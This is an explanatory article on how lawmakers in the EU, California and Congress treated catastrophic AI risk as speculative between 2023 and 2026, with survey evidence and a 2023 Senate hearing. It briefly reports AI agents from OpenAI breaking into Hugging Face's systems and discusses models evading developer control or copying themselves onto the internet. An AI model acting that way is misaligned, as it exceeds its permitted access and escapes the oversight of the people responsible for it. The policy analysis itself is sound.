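# Dismissal of catastrophic AI risks as speculative in legislative debate, 2023 to 2026

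## What lawmakers were asked to regulate, and what "speculative" was taken to mean

Between 2023 and 2026, legislators in the European Union, California and the US Congress proposed rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They justified these rules partly by harms that had not yet happened, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or disable a power grid, or its makers losing control of it. Opponents often called these harms speculative. Some meant that the harms would never happen. Others meant that legislators should first deal with the fraud and discrimination AI already causes, or that the law should regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. A good answer to one of these arguments may not answer the others.

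### The models and the harms

The systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT learn from very large collections of text and can do many tasks. In 2023, EU negotiators called them foundation models. The law they produced, the AI Act, instead uses the term "general-purpose AI model", defined in *Article 3* as a model that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time.

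"Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have used proxies. California's first attempt, the 2024 bill SB 1047, covered companies that spent more than $100 million and used more than a set, very high amount of computing power to train a model. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-5, then still in development, as an example of a model the bill would cover. California's second bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. It sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations in training and puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These proxies measure the resources used to train a model or its developer's revenue, and only indirectly reflect what the model can do.

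SB 53 also sets a numerical threshold for catastrophic risk. It defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A model that coached an untrained person through growing and releasing a pathogen that killed sixty people would clearly qualify. The definition excludes information already available in much the same form from another source, such as a recipe that any search engine can find, so it covers only marginal risk, the danger that the model adds.

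Existential risk is narrower and means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 warned of this, saying AI could "kill us all in a decade". California's threshold of 50 people is roughly eight orders of magnitude below the world's population, and a person can think extinction a fantasy but still worry a good deal about an AI disaster that kills sixty people. Goldman observed that much of the public quarrel over SB 1047 looked like a fight between "doomers" and "accelerationists" over the end of humanity, although the dangers listed in the bill were weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

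Present harms are those already on record, such as deepfake pornography and discrimination by automated systems. One AI executive's example, in the same article, was a scammer who clones your mother's voice and talks you out of five thousand dollars. The AI Act's term "systemic risk" covers large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, including actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, public security or fundamental rights, so a present harm can qualify if it spreads widely enough.

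### How each venue makes a rule, and where an argument can stop it

In the EU, the Commission proposes laws, and the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, must agree on an identical text. They usually reach agreement in trilogues, closed meetings of negotiators from the three institutions. According to *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a parliamentary committee first adopts a negotiating mandate, and the member in charge of the file leads Parliament's team. Parliament and the Council then work through a four-column document, with one column for each institution's position and one for the compromise. The committee and the full Parliament vote on the result. Members can still propose amendments at that point, but Parliament rarely passes any because doing so would reopen negotiations with the Council. Members can also challenge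 a committee's mandate in the full chamber, but between 2019 and 2024 they challenged 20 of 187 mandates and overturned none.

The Council is the better place to stop a law. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, approval takes 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four governments that together represent more than 35% of the population can therefore block a text, and an abstention counts as a vote against. Opponents who call a harm speculative need to persuade only a few large states' governments, and they can do so out of public view. After an inquiry that began in 2017, the European Ombudsman reported that the Council did not systematically record states' positions in its preparatory bodies.

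California's legislature has an 80-member Assembly and a 40-member Senate. In each house, a bill goes through a policy committee and, about four times out of five, a fiscal committee as well (Micheli 2024, *CA Legislative Explainer*). The full house then votes. If the second house amends the bill, the first must vote again. The governor generally has 12 days to sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. This extends to 30 days for the roughly 750 bills that arrive at the end of a session (Micheli 2023, *How a Bill Becomes Law*). Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* calls overrides "extremely rare".

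That gives objectors two good opportunities: they can persuade a committee to narrow a bill, or persuade the governor to veto it. By the time SB 53 came back to an Assembly committee in September 2025, its author had dropped the requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes these changes as made "to address opposition concerns", and lists the exemption for publicly available information among the same concessions. Governor Gavin Newsom's veto ended SB 1047 even though the Senate had passed it by 32 votes to 1, more than the two-thirds an override needs in that house.

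In the US Congress, the difficulty is getting a vote at all. The House and the Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of both houses override a veto. First, a committee usually holds hearings, where members question invited witnesses, and then votes on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. In the Senate, most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to move forward before members amend them and vote on passage. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes an example from outside AI safety, a permitting and energy bill that the Senate advanced by 73 to 25 in November 2026, with amendments and final passage still to come.

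In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they broke it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the House Science Committee cleared eleven bills in July and that none had reached the floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, the part about catastrophic risk, was in a different committee and had not had a hearing. A committee chair who considers the danger remote can stop such a bill without refuting it by leaving it off the calendar, and any bill that has not passed when a two-year Congress ends lapses.

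### Five claims under one word

The first claim is that the harm cannot happen, or is too unlikely to justify a law. President Donald Trump took this position on 14 September 2026, when he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". On the same day, WLRN reported, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He assumed that the rules would ruin the companies, whereas the usual suspicion is that industry leaders warn of the danger because their companies would profit from the rules. So he could deny the danger without sharing that suspicion.

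Answering the claim about probability requires a mechanism and some estimate of how likely it is. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. If the two are multiplied, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts as much as a thousand certain deaths. This is the proponents' strongest argument, but a large death toll adds no weight to a harm that has no credible way of happening. Trump's remark was about AI taking over the world, so it does not address the sixty deaths from a pathogen.

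"Speculative" can also mean that a harm is possible but nobody has demonstrated it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to this objection in June 2024, when he said that the regulation in SB 1047 was too early and that the industry should first reach consensus on "responsible scaling policies", in which a company commits to stronger safeguards as its models gain dangerous abilities. He was asking for agreement on method more than for proof of harm. He plainly did not think the danger imaginary, and in September 2026 he published an essay urging the industry to slow down.

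Safety tests, incident reports, and experiments that outsiders can repeat answer the demand for evidence. The demand can also support a law that makes developers produce the missing evidence. SB 53 does roughly this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and any frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Anthropic supported the bill.

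The argument for addressing present harms first is that legislators have limited time, and any hour they spend on engineered pathogens is one they can't spend helping victims of fraud. A legislator could think an AI-assisted pathogen quite likely and still accept this argument. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team and opposed SB 1047, told Goldman that he would love to see regulation against non-consensual deepfake pornography. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, pointed to other California bills on deepfakes and discrimination and said, "You can't do everything in one bill."

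According to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), Newsom signed three laws against deceptive AI content in elections in 2024, the same year the legislature passed SB 1047. That counts against the strong version of the argument that attention to catastrophic risks displaces work on present harms, though it covers only one state in one year and doesn't show what else staff and advocates might have finished. People can also care about present harms without accepting that argument. After a deepfake of her circulated, Senator Amy Klobuchar called for a right to make platforms remove such content, and by September 2026 she was also revising a broader AI safety bill with the Senate's Republican leader.

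Another objection is that the law regulates the wrong thing. Use-based regulation bases duties on what a system is for and places them on whoever uses it. For example, the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* notes that under the AI Act, anyone who deploys a high-risk system to judge people's creditworthiness must first assess its impact on fundamental rights. Model-based regulation, as in SB 1047, places duties on the developer because of what the model can do, whatever anyone uses it for. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI start-up, told Goldman that "the practical legislation is on the use cases". The first use on his list was autonomous weapons, so he evidently thought that large harms could warrant legislation too.

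More evidence that catastrophe is likely would not persuade someone with this view, because the disagreement is over who can prevent the harm, and at what stage. Proponents can say that if a model evades its user's control, there may be no user left to hold responsible, while critics can say that a developer cannot foresee everything its customers will do. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have divided powers between development and use. For three years it would have overridden, or preempted, state laws on how developers build models, and left state laws on the use of AI in place. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, had a different objection. He favoured making developers accountable but faulted SB 1047 because its wording might also catch public bodies and coalitions of researchers who train models together, a concern that does not depend on whether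 catastrophe is speculative.

The last claim concerns the motives of the people who give the warning. When Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for regulation in May 2023, many observers suspected regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit big firms and that smaller rivals cannot afford. Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, had a different interest in mind. He wrote "EA just doing EA things" when he saw how many of SB 1047's supporters had ties to effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement with a strong concern for existential risk.

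A person can suspect OpenAI's motives and still believe its warnings, since regulatory capture would, if anything, work better if the danger were real. Motive affects how much weight a witness's unsupported word deserves but not the result of a test that outsiders can rerun, so the useful reply is evidence from people with nothing to gain. Proponents of regulation question motives too. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that backed SB 1047, said venture capitalists would oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". Some of the opposition came from companies that had earlier asked for regulation, which is hard to square with the capture theory unless they had wanted weaker rules.

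Speakers rarely distinguish among the five, which is one reason the debates seemed to keep returning to the same arguments. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, programs that carry out tasks without constant human direction, broke into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in is evidence for people who said there was none, but it settles very little for those who want the law to target uses and users.

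### Main episodes, 2023 to 2026

- **May 2023:** Altman asks Congress to regulate AI.
- **14 June 2023:** The European Parliament endorses its negotiating position on the AI Act; the Council had adopted its own in December 2022. European Sources Online gives these dates and the next two.
- **9 December 2023:** Negotiators reach an informal deal on the AI Act.
- **13 March and 21 May 2024:** Parliament and Council approve the Act, which appears in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July.
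- **May 2024:** The California Senate passes SB 1047. Newsom vetoes it later in the year.
- **10 July 2025:** The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes out, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) records.
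- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. On 23 July House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.
- **12 to 14 September 2026:** Amodei calls for a slower pace of development, and Trump makes his "hoax" remark.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the result.
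- **Early December 2026:** Three frontier-model proposals are on the table in Congress, and by the account of Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, none of them would override stronger state laws.

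## Spring and summer 2023: the argument that present harms should come first

The argument that legislators should prioritize present harms took shape in 2023 as a reply to two public warnings. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 2,000 people signed within three days, among them Elon Musk and the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some of the names were fake, including Xi Jinping's. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* also reported that the Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor.

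### The warnings and the replies

The letter cited Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, usually known as "Stochastic Parrots". On 31 March 2023 the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published their response. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real media, but objected that it steered discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way. They named three such harms: companies exploit workers and take other people's data to make products that enrich a few; synthetic media spread, reproducing oppression and polluting the information people rely on; and power becomes concentrated in a few hands, which worsens inequality. They wrote that "it is dangerous to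 distract ourselves" with a fantasy of AI utopia or apocalypse.

They wanted legislators to require companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and to hold companies accountable for their products' outputs. These duties apply to a developer regardless of what its customers do, so the 2023 argument was compatible with model-based regulation. A year later Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, used a similar ranking of harms in a letter to Wiener opposing SB 1047, a model-based bill.

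In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Two Oxford professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), answered on 15 May that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to today's problems. At the end of the month, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI scientists and chief executives, that reducing extinction risk from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

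One reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), came out on 31 May and shifted the argument from attention to power. It argued that the greatest risks from technology have come from the people who control it and use it to accumulate wealth and influence. It said the industry leaders who signed the one-sentence statement were best placed to do that, and that the rules they proposed for future rogue systems would strengthen their position further. In June, machine learning researchers made a milder version of the case in The Conversation's *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, which treated AI superior to humans at everything as even more speculative than human-level AI.

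*Nature*'s editors then gave the argument its most prominent platform in an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), quotes their claim that the picture of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors also objected that this picture spurs nations to race one another and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate discussion of what to regulate.

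In August 2023 Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, addressed regulators in a Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed existing harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that managers use to underpay workers. They cited the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to President Joe Biden that summer, which they called toothless, as evidence that talk of extinction was already influencing government. They also compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that produces fortunes at random. This claim about the technology's abilities is hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face three years later, but their ranking of harms does not depend on it.

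The best-known official use of these ideas was Vice President Kamala Harris's speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined the British government's AI Safety Summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she first described AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons that could endanger millions of lives. She then described an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether each harm was "not existential" for the person or the family. She called on governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk" and did not say that present harms should come first. The executive order Biden had signed that week required developers to submit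 the results of safety tests to the government.

The British House of Lords came closer to the critics' view that present harms should come first. It called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (undated) reports the Lords' position, along with a complaint from the global South that rich countries can worry about future suffering while ignorant of present suffering.

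### The argument in premises

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows.

1. A legislature has limited time, staff and political goodwill, so work on one AI problem leaves less for the others.
2. Present harms are documented and fall on identifiable people. Catastrophic harms have not yet happened.
3. Talk of future catastrophe moves the agenda towards the companies that cause the present harms. Their executives become the experts whom lawmakers consult, and the rules they discuss concern future systems instead of the products they sell today.
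4. When lawmakers cannot do everything, people already suffering harm have the stronger claim on them.

Therefore lawmakers should deal with present harms first.

The claims about scarce time, documented harm and distraction are empirical. The premise about who has the stronger claim is moral, and writers in 2023 mostly left it unstated, perhaps because it seemed obvious. The conclusion doesn't follow without that premise, because a legislator could accept all the empirical claims and still think that a state's first duty is to prevent mass death.

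Few people dispute that legislative time is scarce, though how scarce varies between legislatures. The claim that present harms are documented is strong for wrongful arrests and deepfakes, which have named victims and often court files. It is weaker for the concentration of power, which DAIR's statement listed alongside them, because nobody can point to a particular person it harmed on a particular day, and the worst of it may also lie in the future.

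Price's paper contains the most developed reply to the moral premise. His rule is that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, which Price offers as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from AI that could end the species. Since some leading scientists think the danger is far greater, he says, the burden of proof is on people who want to set it aside. He considers the objection that his rule would forbid almost anything if someone claimed a big enough disaster, and answers that the objection does not apply to AI because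 the probabilities experts claim are far from tiny.

This argument works well against an editorial that asked people to stop talking about the danger, but less well against someone who only wants to vote on deepfakes first. A legislator can take a danger seriously without putting it at the top of the calendar. A deepfake law would almost certainly help someone this year, while a catastrophe law may require the wrong test. Price himself concedes that limited time and money force choices. Still, legislators do not always favor identifiable victims. Aviation law, for example, protects passengers whom nobody can name in advance. And a legislature that passes a deepfake law two years late has failed the victims of those two years but can still help later ones, whereas a late law against an engineered pandemic may help nobody.

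The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms is the one premise that evidence can test, and much of the rest of the argument depends on it. If such talk does not reduce attention to present harms, the argument is only advice about which to address first.

Swoboda and colleagues broke the argument into separate causal claims and found little support for any of them. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. AI executives did have a large voice, but tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their products, and they did so by playing down the dangers. On legislation, the paper cites Newsom, who signed deepfake bills and vetoed SB 1047. This example is weaker evidence than it appears, because a vetoed bill has still taken up hearings,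 floor votes and months of its author's time. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper's reasoning deserves more weight than its conclusion.

### The survey experiments

The best-known test of the distraction claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through the survey platform Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender and let nobody take part twice.

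In each study the researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short lead texts, one group about AI as a threat to human existence, one about immediate harms such as bias, and one about benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three questions: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction premise holds for individuals, people who have just read about extinction should give immediate harms lower ratings.

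The table shows how ratings changed among people who read the existential-risk headlines. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted their P-values for the number of tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Rating | Scale | First measured | Study 3, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 in Study 1 (adjusted P below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
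| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18 in Study 1 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | +0.36 in Study 2 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | −0.42 in Study 2 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

As expected, the headlines raised fear of catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In Study 3, which asked the same question on a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after the adjustment. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

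The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the impact that people in Study 2 expected from immediate risks. The distraction premise predicts such a fall, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance, and Study 3 did not reproduce it. The reported figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the Study 3 effect, so a fall as large as the earlier one looks unlikely among Americans. But half the people in Study 2 were British and Study 3 had no British participants, so the fall may have occurred mainly among British people.

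Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They expected both to have about the same impact. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (undated) goes further, citing the experiments as having shown that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

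The experiments cannot support so broad a conclusion. They asked every participant about immediate harms, whereas in a legislature a committee chair decides whether anyone asks. Participants also read about extinction without losing any other information, but a hearing has a fixed number of witnesses, so a chief executive who testifies about superintelligence takes the place of someone who could have testified about wage theft. A senator may remain just as concerned about discrimination and still spend the afternoon on something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the study similarly, as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open the effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts the study with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas leave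 documented harms out of view.

Later research on messaging suggests that warnings of catastrophe may compete poorly for public attention anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, concluded that communication about extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. Concern about AI rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. This gives campaigners for catastrophic-risk laws a practical reason to talk about present harms, though the findings have little to do with what persuades a legislative committee.

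### Bills and hearings

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that members of Congress proposed 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, the year of the two warnings. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, up 440% from 2022. Attention to catastrophe was therefore not competing for a share of a fixed number of bills. But ChatGPT's release in late 2022 may explain some of the growth, and the totals don't show whether bills on discrimination would have multiplied faster without the warnings.

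A count by subject is more relevant to the question. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) classifies 684 enacted and proposed federal documents on AI, dating from January 2020 to January 2026, by which risks they cover and whether they set out detailed measures. A document can appear in several rows.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
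|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

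Fraud gets the most mentions, and rogue AI, the subject that most annoyed the critics of 2023, is near the bottom. Catastrophe in the broader sense, including weapons and dangerous capabilities, gets more mentions than discrimination. Two of the complaints in the DAIR statement, about workers and about concentrated power, got almost no coverage, but this doesn't support the distraction premise because lawmakers were not busy with rogue AI. Hung and colleagues suggest another explanation, that risks matching an established category of regulation get more detail, while harms that are politically complex, build up slowly or have no clearly responsible party get a few vague sentences. Even the coverage of fraud is limited, since only 20% of the documents that discuss it also mention the financial sector.

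A language model classified the documents for this count, after the project had compared several models with human reviewers on just six documents. The archive leaves out general laws against fraud and discrimination that also apply to AI, so the count probably understates how much law covers present harms. It measures what officials and legislators wrote, not how many hours committees spent, and it does not compare the years before and after the warnings. The count makes wholesale displacement look unlikely but cannot rule out a smaller effect.

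Hearings would be a better place to look, because they do have a limited number of places for witnesses. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024 and concluded that their focus sidelined current harms, including automated scams against older people and environmental damage that falls disproportionately on Black communities. This is the most direct support for the distraction premise from inside a legislature. However, the passage concerns the senators' belief in AI's tremendous potential benefits. According to the study, senators often repeated industry witnesses' hopeful claims without the witnesses' qualifications. Promises of future benefit may therefore displace present harms from the agenda at least as effectively as warnings of disaster do, and the companies have a clearer interest in the promises.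 Thematic analysis also depends on the analyst's judgement, and without comparable hearings that didn't discuss the future, it cannot establish what the senators would have discussed instead.

### Shared remedies and separate bills

One reply to the argument is that present and catastrophic harms have common causes and remedies. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had made part of this case before the letters, arguing that harms from today's AI could magnify other existential risks. For example, synthetic media that destroy trust in public-health advice would make an engineered pandemic harder to contain. In August 2023 two doctoral researchers, Brauner and Chan, wrote in TIME that doomsday risks were no reason to stop discussing present harms (*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*). According to the magazine's summary, they argued that work on current problems could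 help prevent extinction.

Critics of existential-risk talk have made the same point but drawn the opposite conclusion. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that flawed and rather stupid AI is more likely than superintelligence to cause mass death, for example inside a nuclear strike system. Work on present concerns would therefore counter the longer-term dangers too. If that is right, a legislature that puts present harms first gets much of its protection against catastrophe without separate measures.

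The overlap between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe depends on the remedy. Disclosure, incident reports and developer liability serve both purposes, and the "Stochastic Parrots" group wanted developers to disclose what they build and answer for its output. But many present harms come from systems that no frontier-model law would reach, such as the facial recognition that led to the young father's imprisonment in Harris's example. The software that cancelled the old man's health plan would probably fall below SB 53's computing threshold too. Conversely, a right to have deepfakes removed would not stop a model from coaching someone through growing a pathogen. Swoboda and colleagues, who think the distraction argument is weak, concede a trade-off, since removing bias from training data might be a priority for present harms but make no difference to existential risk.

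The other reply is that a legislature can pass several bills, as American states have done. Three states passed laws in 2023 on generative AI and deepfakes in political advertising. California has laws on both deepfakes and catastrophic risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) records that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on catastrophic risk, in December 2025. When a legislature can hold many votes, limited time is a real but mild constraint, and anyone who says that a catastrophic-risk bill keeps fraud victims from getting a law should be able to name that law.

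The reply that lawmakers can address both kinds of harm fails when Congress can pass few AI bills. Lack of consensus was already the main obstacle to a comprehensive AI law in 2023, and the eleven House committee bills of July 2026 had still not reached the floor by mid-September. If leaders make room for only one AI bill in a two-year Congress, a bill on pathogens competes with a bill on fraud. If both pass, the laws would still compete for attention if one small office with a handful of technical staff had to enforce them.

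The argument that a legislature can in principle pass several bills fails most completely when the bills are joined in a bargain. If Congress adopted safety rules for frontier models on condition that federal law override state AI laws, including those against deepfakes and discrimination, people with documented injuries would lose legal protections they already had.

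## How Congress received the warnings in 2023

In 2023, Congress was a long way from any such bargain. Senators were still asking what the technology could do, and much of that questioning took place in the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its senior minority member. Some of the people who had warned of catastrophe testified under oath at its hearings.

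### 16 May: Altman, Marcus and Montgomery

The 16 May hearing took place two weeks before the one-sentence statement on extinction. Blumenthal opened it by playing remarks that ChatGPT had written, read in a voice that software had cloned from his speeches. He listed harms he thought were already visible, including disinformation, housing discrimination and voice-cloning fraud, and said perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. His witnesses were Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticizing current AI.

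In his opening statement, Altman said government intervention would be critical as models grew more powerful, and suggested licences and tests for models above some threshold of ability. He did not say what such models might do, so Blumenthal raised the subject. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal quoted Altman as having called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then immediately said, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Blumenthal said this was his own biggest long-term nightmare and asked Altman for his.

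Altman answered by talking about jobs. He said that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", that it did tasks and not whole jobs, and that the jobs of the future would be better. Montgomery and Marcus also talked about jobs, but Marcus then told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what was. When Altman got another chance to answer, he said he feared that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He said this harm could happen in many ways but didn't name any. Hawley then asked about elections.

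Altman was partly responsible for the senator's reinterpretation of the extinction warning. He did not correct the senator at his first opportunity, and his answer at the second was vague.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was the only senator to ask directly what to do about AI that might kill everyone. He told the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might damage it by regulating it anyway, and that a "berserk wing of the artificial intelligence community" could use it to kill everyone. Then he asked for two or three rules in plain English. Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licences. He also proposed independent audits and safety tests before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Marcus wanted a safety review like the one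 the Food and Drug Administration gives medicines before a product reaches 100 million people, a monitoring agency that could recall products, and money for safety research. Montgomery called for disclosure and rules for the riskiest uses, which was IBM's position throughout. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules.

Two Democrats also got specific answers from Altman. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for something so vast. Altman replied that he wanted licences for artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for what models could already do. AGI is usually taken to mean machines that match or exceed people in every relevant ability, and Altman said it "may take a long time". Hirono agreed, and told Montgomery that regulating uses would probably not be enough, since the same tool can be used for a joke or for election fraud.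 Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked where a law should draw its line. Altman said computing power was the easiest measure but a model's abilities were a more accurate one. He suggested two abilities as thresholds, manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs and helping to create novel biological agents. Ossoff then moved on to police searches, privacy and children. California later adopted computing power as the measure in SB 53.

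Senators spent most of the morning on other subjects. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked who would pay Garth Brooks when a model imitated his songs. Klobuchar had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about a crowded polling station in Minnesota, and it sent voters to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked about languages other than English, and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, about the power of a few companies. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that Chinese systems would promote the values of the Communist Party. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI with nuclear power stations, which cannot be built without a licence. Altman and Marcus agreed with him that an agency should license AI tools, but Montgomery did not. Graham also said that any international body would fail unless it dealt with China, and asked whether AI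 could let a drone choose its own target. Altman said that it could, but that nobody should allow it.

The senators largely asked about subjects they already worked on. Klobuchar chaired the Rules Committee, had just introduced a bill on political advertising, and had another with Kennedy to help news organisations bargain with the big platforms. Blackburn represents Nashville's songwriters. Coons chaired the subcommittee on intellectual property and had hearings planned on AI and copyright. With seven minutes each, senators asked about issues on which they already had a bill or a constituency, and they had neither for the risk of machines escaping human control.

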